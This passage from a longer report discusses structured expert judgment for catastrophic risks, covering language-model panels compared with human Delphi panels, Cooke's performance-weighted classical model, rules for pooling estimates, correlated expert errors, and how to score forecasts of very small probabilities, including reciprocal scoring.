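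Both people and the language model made estimates for the ransomware model, so their answers can be compared. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if three quantities were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The human panel's estimate of how much AI increases the total damage was larger than the language model's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The language model also sometimes predicted less danger from a more capable AI, which makes no sense when the more capable AI can do everything the other can.

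The study's ranges caused a further problem. For quantities, it calculates an average from the lowest, most likely and highest values with the formula (low + 4 × most likely + high) / 6. If an attack most likely costs $1 million but could cost anything from $0.5 million to $19.5 million, the average is $4 million. If an estimator narrows the range to $0.5 million to $1.5 million and keeps the same most likely value, the average falls to $1 million. In two of the eight models without a human panel, AI appeared to make attacks less harmful, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to overly narrow ranges. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. That advice is sound, especially for catastrophes, where most of the expected harm lies at the far end of the range.

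### Panels of language models

Lorenz and Fritz tested more thoroughly whether language models could replace a Delphi panel. They began with questions that have known answers, asking how well a certain AI system would do on a hacking benchmark, given the scores of other systems. Panels of five imaginary experts, all running on GPT-5.1 or all on Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other systems' average. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, most of this skill disappeared. That suggests the panels were using real information, but filling a gap in a table of similar scores is much easier than forecasting something new. The panels' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

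They also repeated three human-expert studies with language models. In the pilot on malware, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5.0. Matching one panel is weak evidence of accuracy when another, equally qualified panel disagrees with it. On the melting of ice sheets, the language models' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median. The models' estimates were generally close to the experts' when there was a known starting point, but differed more on long-range questions and open-ended quantities, where people planning for catastrophes most need help.

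Adding more imaginary experts does little to fix this. Different characters on the same language model disagreed by 2.4 points in the first round, but by only 0.5 after exchanging views. The same character on different language models disagreed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Five characters on one model are therefore closer to one adviser asked five times than to five advisers. Organisers also can't count on techniques designed for people. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), a preregistered set of five experiments, found that asking a language model for several estimates does not reliably remove its biases.

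The case for using language models to test a questionnaire is stronger. One question in the ransomware study was about the amount that a paying victim hands over. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those victims pay $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz noticed that their panels' answers were oddly low. They found from the written reasons that four of the five imaginary experts in each panel had multiplied the two figures, which gives $165,000 per successful attack. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. A ministry could put its draft questions to several language models in an afternoon, check the reasons for misunderstandings, and correct the wording before consulting the experts.

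## Weighting and combining the answers

Experts can still disagree widely after a careful procedure. Suppose that five of them discuss the question and then give a catastrophe probabilities of 0.0001%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 30%. The mean is 6.7%, the median is 0.4%, and another common formula gives about 0.22%. The choice of rule for pooling the answers, or combining them into one probability, can therefore change the result by a factor of 30. The organisers also have to decide whether to give all five experts equal weight.

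### Testing experts on questions with known answers

The best-known method for weighting experts unequally is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. It tests experts on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't, and gives more weight to those who answer well. The formulas below follow *Appendix 1. Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*.

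Seed questions should come from the experts' own field, because skill at general-knowledge questions is a poor guide to skill at technical ones. A panel on laboratory pandemics might be asked how many infections a country's high-containment laboratories reported last year. Each expert answers with three values, called quantiles. Suppose Mara, a biosafety officer, says 10, 30 and 50. She means there is a 5% chance that the true number is 10 or lower, a 50% chance that it is 30 or lower and a 95% chance that it is 50 or lower. Her answers divide the possible values into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

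If those probabilities are right, the true values should fall into the four intervals in about those proportions over many questions. To measure the mismatch, the organisers work out the share sⱼ of true values that fell into each interval and compare it with the expected share pⱼ:

I(s, p) = Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ / pⱼ)

I(s, p) is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score for N seed questions is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were correct would, through bad luck, get a value of 2N × I(s, p) at least as large as the one observed. This probability comes from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that bad luck is a very poor explanation for the mismatch.

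Suppose there are ten seed questions. One true value falls below Mara's 5% quantile, four fall in each of her two middle intervals, and one falls above her 95% quantile. For Jonas, a virologist on the same panel, four true values fall below his 5% quantile, one falls in the lower middle interval, two fall in the upper middle interval, and three fall above his 95% quantile.

- Mara: I = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.044. Then 2N × I = 0.89, and her calibration score is about 0.83.
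- Jonas: I = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) = 1.057. Then 2N × I = 21.1, and his calibration score is about 0.0001.

Jonas was 90% sure of each of his ranges, but seven out of ten did not contain the true value. Real experts can do worse. In *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, Cooke (2014) describes a panel of 13 information security experts who answered ten seed questions about attack rates. The best expert scored 0.314, and the worst, whose ranges contained only one of the ten true values, scored about 0.00000005.

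An expert could protect a calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the classical model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. The organisers first fix a range of possible values that covers every expert's quantiles and the true value, with a margin on each side. In the simplest version, the score for one question is Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / wⱼ), where wⱼ is the fraction of that range that the expert's jth interval takes up. If the range runs from 0 to 100, Mara's answers of 10, 30 and 50 score 0.58. Jonas's answers of 20, 30 and 40 span half the width and score 1.16. An expert's information score is the average over all the seed questions. For simplicity, suppose these two figures are also the averages.

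The weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off, α:

weight = calibration score × information score if the calibration score is at least α, and 0 otherwise.

With no cut-off, Mara's weight is 0.83 × 0.58, or 0.48, and Jonas's is about 0.0001. His ranges are twice as informative, but her calibration score is about 8,000 times his, so she gets nearly all the weight. The method is deliberately designed to favour calibration in this way. Calibration scores vary far more between experts than information scores do, so informativeness mainly affects the relative weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

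To choose the cut-off α, the organisers try different values. For each one, they combine the remaining experts' answers and score the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. They then keep the value that gives the best score. They need some cut-off because otherwise an expert might gain weight by stating quantiles they don't believe. The best cut-off often excludes even experts with good scores, if their answers add nothing to the others'.

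The organisers then apply the weights to the real question. For a probability, they take the weighted mean of the experts' answers. For a quantity, they average the experts' whole distributions rather than their quantiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert who is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts think is very unlikely to contain the value, while averaging their distributions keeps both original ranges as possibilities.

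### Do performance weights predict better?

Equal weights are simpler, but experts differ in how good they are at this task, which leaves room to improve on equal weights. In the 49 studies that Cooke and his co-authors analysed, only 140 of 530 experts had a calibration score above 0.05. Below that level, statisticians conventionally stop attributing an expert's poor calibration to chance. Most panels had one or two experts who scored above it, but they could not be identified by reputation. According to Cooke, weights based on how often other scientists cite an expert did about as well as equal weights, and worse than weights based on seed questions.

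Performance weights naturally do well on the seed questions used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weights beat equal weights on those questions in 32 of 33 studies. It is fairer to set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. If there are ten questions, they can be split in 45 ways into eight for setting the weights and two for the test, and researchers can average the results over all 45.

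Cooke and colleagues ran this test on their 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of such a lopsided result would be about one in five million. Performance weights typically scored 1.63 times as high (calibration times information). The ratio was 2.0 where a single expert received all the weight and 1.4 elsewhere, so the gain depends heavily on having one very good expert on the panel.

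All of that gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, performance weights averaged a calibration score of 0.43, and equal weights averaged 0.54. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so neither score is bad. But someone planning for a catastrophe may not want to give up any calibration for narrower ranges, because the worst outcomes lie at the far end of a range.

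The gain from performance weighting also shrinks when one looks only at best guesses. Averaging the experts' medians typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as those from equally weighted distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for full distributions and pooling them. Weighting by performance reduced errors by a further factor of only about 1.13.

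Earlier tests had mixed results. A team led by Justin Eggstaff found that performance weights did better in 45 of 62 studies, with a typical ratio of 2.46. The decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time and predicted it using weights based on the rest. Performance weights did better in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two later analyses of this kind disagreed with each other. Cooke objects that the method is biased, because removing a question raises the weight of experts who did badly on it, and those weights are then used to predict that same question. The objection is reasonable, since removing a single question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more, which also shows how much a weight can depend on a few questions.

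Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, tested forecasts of political, economic and military events from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. From the third year, they put the previous year's most accurate forecasters into one group without telling them. That group did better than the others each time, but not by a statistically significant margin. Weighting its members' forecasts by performance improved the group's accuracy slightly, but again not significantly, and the test used the same questions that were used to set the weights.

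Some experts may still have scored worse than others only because they were tired or unlucky with the questions. To check this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If only luck separated the experts, the real panels would have resembled the shuffled ones, and the panel's average calibration score would have exceeded 95% of the shuffled scores in about 2.5 of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Differences between experts therefore persist from one seed question to another, although the analysis suggests that luck alone may explain them in about a fifth of the panels.

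### Does the skill carry over to the real question?

All these tests except the tournament used seed questions both to set the weights and to check them, but the organisers convened each panel to answer other questions. Cooke (2008) himself said the most important issue in Clemen's criticism was whether the advantage persists beyond the seed questions, and Colson and Cooke concede that a true test of this is rarely possible.

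The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubt that an advantage on seed questions carries over to the real question. In Rae and Alexander's summary of the dispute, Bolger and Rowe argue that seed questions mostly test skill at expressing uncertainty. A specialist who knows less but gives sensibly wide ranges can outscore a better specialist who is overconfident, without necessarily doing better on the real question. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration rather than knowledge, and that there is no reason to think good calibration disappears on the real question. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), he also complained that his critics had not used the large public record of expert performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle the matter.

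Both sides are partly right. The shuffling test is good evidence that an expert's calibration persists within a subject, which is more than Bolger and Rowe's argument suggests. But how well it carries over to the real question must depend on how similar that question is to the seed questions, and for catastrophes the two can be very different.

Mara's score shows that she knows how sure to be about laboratory infections. It is excellent evidence in her favour if the panel wants to know how often a worker at a similar laboratory will become infected in the next ten years, but almost irrelevant to the probability that a terrorist group will try to make a virus. An organiser who has split the question into steps can therefore use performance weights for the steps that have good seed questions and equal weights for the others.

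The seed questions test whether true values fall outside an expert's range about 10% of the time. An expert can pass that test and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand when giving something a one-in-a-million chance. Ten questions, or even a hundred, provide almost no information about how well an expert estimates probabilities that small.

For extinction through AI, organisers could write seed questions about next year's benchmark scores or the number of reported incidents. Good answers would be weak evidence of skill on the larger question, on which nobody has had feedback. Wright and colleagues conclude that when feedback is missing and the event is far in the future, an analyst can only check whether an expert's probabilities are consistent with each other.

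A very bad score is more useful here than a good one. An expert like Jonas, who is 90% sure and wrong most of the time in his own field, has given people a reason to distrust his confidence on harder questions. A good score on a few questions may just be luck. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the true answer only half the time, they still have about a 5% chance of containing it on at least eight of ten questions. On a panel of 20 such experts, one would probably look well calibrated.

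### The Greenland ice sheet

Cooke and colleagues describe the classical model as a key support for decisions during the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat from 1995 to 2018. An eruption is a favourable case because volcanologists can find out within months whether some of their forecasts were right.

Melting ice sheets are a harder case. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall used the classical model to estimate how much ice sheets would add to sea level this century. In the 2012 round, one expert was 95% sure that Greenland would contribute less than 15 cm by 2100, while another put that limit at 120 cm. The panel's 95% limit was about 80 cm with equal weights and, according to Cooke, close to 30 cm with performance weights. A town that wanted protection against all but the worst 5% of outcomes would build much higher sea walls if it used equal weights.

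Performance weights are a sensible choice here if the seed questions were close to the real one, but the lower limit rests on few people. In *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall*, de Vries and van de Wal (2016) point out that only five of the 13 experts kept more than a negligible weight. They also object that the panel estimated how fast each ice sheet would be adding to sea level in 2100, and that Bamber and Aspinall then needed their own assumptions to turn those rates into a total for the century. Above all, they think the pooled figure hides the most striking result, that specialists disagreed widely because nobody fully understands how ice sheets break up.

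A later panel, held in 2018 with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, shows how unstable the weights can be. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight from at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. This analysis therefore supports the method in general better than it supports the particular weights in any one study.

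Some researchers would rather not pool experts' answers at all. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shares some of the doubts about seed questions but also rejects Bolger and Rowe's view that policymakers need a single representation of an uncertain quantity. If a sea wall would be worth building on every expert's figures, the town doesn't need a pooled figure. But the Greenland experts' answers supported different decisions, and a town that refuses to combine them still has to choose a height for its wall. Organisers can address most of Morgan's concern by publishing the individual answers next to the pooled result, with enough detail for others to repeat the calculation, which De Vries and van de Wal tried and failed to do for the published ice-sheet averages.

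### Choosing a pooling rule

Many panels on catastrophe have no usable seed questions, so the organisers weight everyone equally. The result then depends heavily on the formula used to combine the answers, as it does for the five experts who answered 0.0001%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 30%.

The mean, 6.7%, is the right estimate if exactly one of the five experts understands the danger and each is equally likely to be that person. Each answer then has a one-in-five chance of being correct, so the overall probability is their average. But almost 90% of the mean comes from the expert who answered 30%. If the organisers gave that expert only a 5% chance of being right and divided the remaining 95% equally among the others, the figure would fall to 2.3%. Anyone who relies on the mean should therefore examine the highest answer, and the reasons for it, with particular care.

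The median, 0.4%, is the middle answer. It protects the result against an expert who has misread the question or is exaggerating to influence policy. If the expert at 30% changed to 90%, the median would stay the same. That is a drawback if the extreme expert knows something the others do not. The medians for separate causes also need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose three experts each give a 1% chance of catastrophe, but each expects a different cause and rules out the other two. The median for the total is 1%, but the median for each cause is 0%.

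The geometric mean of odds works on a scale of ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 3% becomes 0.03/0.97, or 0.031. The organisers multiply the five experts' odds together and take the fifth root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × o₄ × o₅)^(1/5) = 0.0022, which is a probability of about 0.22%.

This rule suits experts who have much the same evidence and whose estimates are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Also, if everyone learns something that doubles their odds, the pooled odds double too, whereas the mean can depend on whether one pools before or after the update.

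Its weakness is that it is very sensitive to tiny numbers. If the lowest expert changes from 0.0001% to 0.01%, the pooled figure rises from 0.22% to 0.55%, while the mean barely moves. If that expert says zero, the pooled figure is zero, whatever the other four believe. Few people can tell one chance in a million from one in ten thousand, and the public's answers about extinction showed that changing the answer format can shift an estimate by far more than this hundredfold difference, so it is unwise to let the difference more than double the result.

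| Rule | Result for the five experts | What it assumes | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.7% | One expert is right, and each is equally likely to be | Estimating expected losses, after checking the highest answers |
| Median | 0.4% | Extreme answers are mostly mistakes | Describing what a typical panel member thinks |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.22% | Everyone has similar evidence, with errors that multiply | Forecasters with good records who take care over small numbers |
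| Performance-weighted mean | Depends on the weights | Skill on the seed questions carries over | Questions very similar to the seeds |

When experts disagree this widely, a treasury deciding how much to spend on prevention should normally start from the mean. The other two rules give almost no weight to a one-in-five chance that the danger is very large, which accounts for most of the expected harm. A journalist reporting what experts think should give the median and the full range. Reporting 6.7% as the panel's opinion would be misleading, since four of the five experts consider it too high.

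### Moving the result towards 0 or 1

Sometimes a pooled figure should be more extreme than any of the answers it combines. Suppose dams of a certain type have a 1% chance of failing in the next ten years. One inspector finds a crack in such a dam and raises the estimate to 4%. A colleague, who has not heard about the crack, finds a blocked drain and also says 4%. Every rule in the table gives 4%. But if the two faults are independent pieces of evidence, each multiplies the odds of failure by a little over four, and together they raise the probability to about 15%. If both inspectors had found the same crack, the pooled figure should stay at 4%.

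Forecasters often make this kind of correction by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes probabilities above 50% towards 100% and those below 50% towards 0%. They choose the power that would have worked best on past questions. Another reason for the correction is that random error has more room to raise a 1% estimate than to lower it, so an average of careless answers tends to be too close to 50%.

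For rare catastrophes, the usual formula can make the estimate less accurate. With a power of 1.5, it changes the inspectors' 4% to about 0.8%, although their evidence justifies 15%. This happens because the formula moves the estimate away from 50%, when it should move it away from the inspectors' starting point of 1%. The same power would cut the five experts' geometric mean of odds from 0.22% to about 0.01%.

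The correction is therefore justified when the experts have separate evidence, the organisers know the starting point, and a record of similar questions shows how strong the correction should be. Forecasts of elections and wars can meet these conditions. Forecasts of extinction have no record of outcomes, and specialists have largely read the same arguments, so organisers should normally leave a pooled probability of extinction uncorrected.

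### Why a hundred experts may be worth two

Averaging works because people's separate mistakes partly cancel. If one expert overestimates a danger because of a vivid memory and another underestimates it because of an arithmetic slip, their average may be close to the truth. But if both take the same error from a textbook, averaging does not remove it, and neither does adding more experts who used that book.

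Suppose that all the experts' errors are typically of the same size, and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of n such experts is then only as reliable as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of experts = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 experts with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 100/50.5, or about two. It cannot exceed 1/r, which here is two, however large the panel. Suppose a single expert is typically wrong by a factor of ten. The average of 100 independent experts, taken on a ratio scale, would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.3. With a correlation of 0.5, it would typically be wrong by a factor of about five.

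Correlations of roughly this size occur in real panels. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed 40 panels with 698 experts in total. He worked out where each true value fell within each expert's distribution and found that these positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. This is not quite the same as the r in the formula, but if r were 0.39, a panel of 11 would be worth about 2.2 independent experts and a panel of 100 about 2.5.

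Larger panels did not have smaller errors in these data, and averaging the experts' medians was barely better than picking a panel member at random. The average error was about 23,000 times the true value, compared with 6.3 times for the best-calibrated expert on each panel. Cooke concludes that organisers should look for better experts rather than larger panels. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a few questions with true values close to zero can produce huge percentage errors, and because he used the same questions to pick the best experts and to judge them. The advice is still sound, since the formula leads to a similar conclusion without relying on those averages.

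Agreement does not show that a panel is right. Cooke found that agreement was a good sign in well-calibrated panels and a bad sign in panels that were not, so it doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know which kind of panel they have. If 100 AI researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, they may have 100 separate reasons, or they may all have been persuaded by the same few essays. Their written reasons are better evidence of which is true than their shared estimate is.

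Organisers can improve a panel more by lowering the correlation between its members' errors than by adding people. Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and adding ten more like them raises that only to 1.9. If replacing some of the original ten with people from other fields who used different evidence lowered the average correlation to 0.2, the figure would be 3.6. The newcomers would need to know enough to be useful, because unrelated errors help little if they are much larger. For a panel on engineered pandemics, a historian of terrorism or a hospital planner might therefore add more than an eleventh virologist.

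## Checking a very small probability

A varied and well-briefed panel can still estimate a probability at 1% when the true figure is 0.1%. Comparing the panel's past forecasts with what happened can reveal such errors, but for small probabilities this takes a great many forecasts.

### How long a record has to be

Suppose that Nina gives every event in a long series a probability of 1%, Omar gives every one 0.1%, and Omar is right. Each time an event fails to happen, the evidence shifts towards Omar by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. If the two start level, the odds in his favour after N independent questions without an event are

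(0.999 / 0.99)^N, which reaches 20 when N = ln 20 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) ≈ 331.

About 330 questions without an event therefore favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. A single question favours it by only 1.009 to 1, so an event that can happen only once, such as human extinction, can't show which forecaster is more accurate.

Even if Omar is right that the probability is 0.1%, there is a 28% chance of at least one event in 330 questions, and a single event would cut the odds in his favour to about 2 to 1. The questions also have to be independent, which questions about the safety of 330 dams on one river would not be. Smaller probabilities require more questions. It takes about 3,300 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01% by the same margin, and 3.3 million to distinguish one in a million from one in ten million.

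Another weakness of a clean record is that it always favours the lowest forecast, even one that is far too low. Suppose a forecaster says the probability of an event is 1 in 100,000 per question when it is really 1 in 1,000. After 330 questions without an event, the record would favour the wrong forecast by 1.4 to 1. A single event would reverse this, favouring the true figure by 100 to 1, but it would take about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

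Financial forecasters meet this problem when they compare predictions of extreme losses. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, shows that the effective sample size is the number of days on which losses exceed the forecast, not the total number of days. If losses should exceed the forecast on 2.5% of days, a 250-day trading year contains only about six such days. When there are few of them, a standard test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster, regardless of which is better. In data for seven stock indices, 18.4% of the statistically significant results that favoured the less cautious forecaster contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious one.

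### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Some critics think that no realistic record could expose a person who exaggerates small risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

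They derive these figures in a footnote. Let ε be G's floor, 0.01. F and G give different probabilities only for events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events F's expected advantage is proportional to ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score, so over all events it is proportional to ε² and ε³. Luck affects the scores much more than this, and its effect on an average of N scores shrinks only as 1/√N. To detect F's advantage, N therefore has to grow as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives 10⁸ and 10¹².

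This argument leaves out the constants. Averaging over all the events, F's advantage comes to ε²/4, or 0.000025, under the logarithmic score and ε³/3, or 0.00000033, under the Brier score. The variance of a single score is 0.25 for the logarithmic rule and 0.039 for the Brier rule. For a 95% chance of coming out ahead, the expected gap has to be 1.645 standard deviations wide, so

N = 1.645² × 2 × variance / advantage²,

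which is about 2 billion for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. On their own assumptions, Narayanan and Kapoor's logarithmic figure is too low.

But both figures are so large mostly because F and G forecast different events. F might draw more questions with a true probability near 50%, on which even a perfect forecaster scores badly. An organiser can remove this source of luck by asking both forecasters the same questions. F and G then give identical answers, and get identical scores, on 99% of them. The variance of the difference between their scores is only about 0.000025 under the logarithmic rule and 0.0000000033 under the Brier rule. Replacing "2 × variance" in the formula with these values gives very different results.

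| Scoring rule | Forecasts needed, different events | Forecasts needed, same events | Of these, questions below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2 billion | 110,000 | 1,100 |
| Brier | 2 trillion | 80,000 | 800 |

The figures for the same events are approximate, because only four or five of the rare events would happen and the formula works best with more of them. Still, they are smaller by a factor of about 20,000 for the logarithmic score and more than 20 million for the Brier score. The last column matters most. The other 99% of the questions contribute nothing to the comparison, so an organiser who asked only about rare events would need around a thousand questions.

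Even this is a hard case, because the true probabilities below G's floor average 0.5% and G exaggerates most of them only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor introduce the problem with a larger gap, between a forecaster who says 1% and one who says one in a million. If about 300 comparable questions passed without an event, the results would favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1. So their claim that such exaggeration is "empirically undetectable" is wrong as a general statement about scoring. It is close to right about extinction, but for a different reason. Nobody has 300 independent questions with known answers that resemble human extinction through AI closely enough for a forecaster's skill on them to carry over to it.

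### Finding rare questions

Insurers, weather services and operators of large fleets of machines have hundreds of comparable rare questions, but to learn how well a forecaster predicts rare events, they have to score these questions separately from ordinary ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the common ones, and gets an average Brier score of about 0.125 (lower is better). Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but is moderately good on the common ones, and gets a better score of about 0.1.

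Anyone checking forecasts also has to choose the questions before knowing the answers. After a financial crash, newspapers look for people who predicted it, and a commentator who predicts a crash every year will be among them. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) concludes that the only remedy is arguably to score all the cases, including those in which nothing extreme happened. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends working out whether there will be enough cases before looking at any outcomes. It tests scoring rules on simulated events with a true probability of 0.1%, using between 2,000 and 20,000 cases.

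Simulations can supply questions about rare events when history can't. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) ran a city-building computer game to a certain point, described the city to 24 AI models, and asked them what would happen next. They replayed the game 1,000 times from the same point to compare each forecast with a known probability rather than a single outcome. On 940 questions about events with a probability of at most 5%, the average true probability was 1.5%. Every model's forecasts were too high on average, with averages ranging from 5% to 30%.

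Some of this exaggeration may come from how the researchers selected the questions. If a forecaster can't tell rare events from common ones, its forecasts will be too high for a set of only rare events and too low for a set of only common ones. The models showed both errors in a second game, a strategy game about rival civilisations. More capable models exaggerated less in the city game, which also suggests that poor discrimination is part of the explanation. The method can't check the smallest probabilities, since 1,000 replays would probably contain no example of a one-in-a-million event. For larger probabilities, simulations are an easy way to test whether a forecaster can tell 2% from 0.2%, but they can't show whether someone who does this well for a simulated city can do it for a real civilisation.

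### The cost of guessing too low or too high

If a forecaster says that an event is impossible and it then happens, the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, prefer it to the Brier score because a forecaster can recover from such a mistake under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor object that scoring penalizes overestimates of small risks very little but underestimates very heavily, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to choose the higher end of the range.

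The table shows the logarithmic scores for an event with a true probability of 0.1%. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Forecast | If nothing happens | If the event happens | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.0101 | −4.6 | −0.0146 |
| 0.1% (correct) | −0.0010 | −6.9 | −0.0079 |
| 0.01% | −0.0001 | −9.2 | −0.0093 |
| 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about a forecast of zero, but for other forecasts, guessing too high is penalized more than guessing too low by the same factor. The average penalty is 0.0067 for guessing ten times too high and 0.0014 for guessing ten times too low. A forecaster would have to guess about 2,300 times too low to lose as much as someone who guesses ten times too high. The person who guesses too high loses a little on almost every question, while the person who guesses too low is slightly ahead until the event happens and then falls far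 behind. In a short contest about very rare events, the person who guesses too low will usually win.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Their best report under either scoring rule is the average, about 0.5%, even though they think there is an even chance that the danger is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median might be closer to what people mean by a "true belief". But the average is the figure this forecaster should bet on, so the scoring rule doesn't distort their report, although the estimate is very uncertain.

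Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock rightly reject scoring rules that deliberately punish underestimates of extinction risk more than overestimates. Some people favor such rules because underestimates are more dangerous, but once a rule rewards exaggeration, nobody can tell how much of a forecast is belief and how much is caution. Policymakers can add their own caution after they receive the forecasts.

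### Scoring forecasters against each other

Scoring rules need a known outcome. For questions that nobody can resolve in time, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a substitute in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into two separate teams, and each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast. Those who come closest win a prize. Organisers can then score forecasts about the year 2100 within days.

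Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can encourage them to look for the truth if they expect someone else to do so. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie have to forecast the number of deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these would win the prize, and nobody could gain by changing their answer alone. But suppose everyone knows that at least one of the three will always do the serious modelling, and everyone believes that serious modelling leads to the same answer. Then the only way to be sure of matching is to do the modelling too.

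The mathematical version makes the assumptions clearer. Each forecaster gets a separate piece of evidence that is noisy but right on average. The best report is a weighted average:

report = [α × own best estimate + π × expected forecast of the others] / (α + π),

where α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Because everyone's evidence is right on average, a forecaster's best guess about the others is the same as their best guess about the world. The two terms agree, and the forecaster reports an honest estimate.

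Karger, Monrad and colleagues discuss how reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another team's forecast, can fail. Forecasters may expect the other team to be biased, ignore evidence that only they have, make little effort, or collude. The researchers suggest using large teams, so that the other team is likely to find the same evidence. If each member of a 50-person team independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.5%. Keeping membership anonymous makes collusion harder, and using forecasters with good reputations should limit laziness and bias.

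They also tested the method in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people, randomly divided into three groups, to forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices at the end of the month. They promised one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and told the third that nobody would score its forecasts. On best guesses, the matching group did as well as the accuracy group, and both beat the unscored group. This is good evidence that prizes for matching encourage effort. But when the researchers also scored the high and low ends of people's ranges, the matching group did significantly worse than the accuracy group, which is a drawback for forecasts of catastrophe.

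The more serious limitation is that all these questions had a month to run and plenty of data. People who looked up last week's COVID-19 cases got evidence that was roughly right on average. Suppose instead that everyone has read the same mistaken essay and believes that a risk is 3%, when it is really 0.03%. Their answers will match perfectly, and they will win prizes for a shared error. If one of them sees the mistake but expects everyone else to say 3%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, the formula gives a report of about 2.3%, which hides most of the correction.

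Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want to use reciprocal scoring for existential risks, but they accept that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions" and recommend treating such scores warily. Narayanan and Kapoor add that once a tournament has published its medians, later forecasters can start from those to predict other people's answers, which is easier than studying the question. Reciprocal scores are therefore useful for finding out whether people have worked hard and understood each other's arguments, but a good score should not increase anyone's confidence that a tiny probability is right.

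### When the argument itself may be wrong

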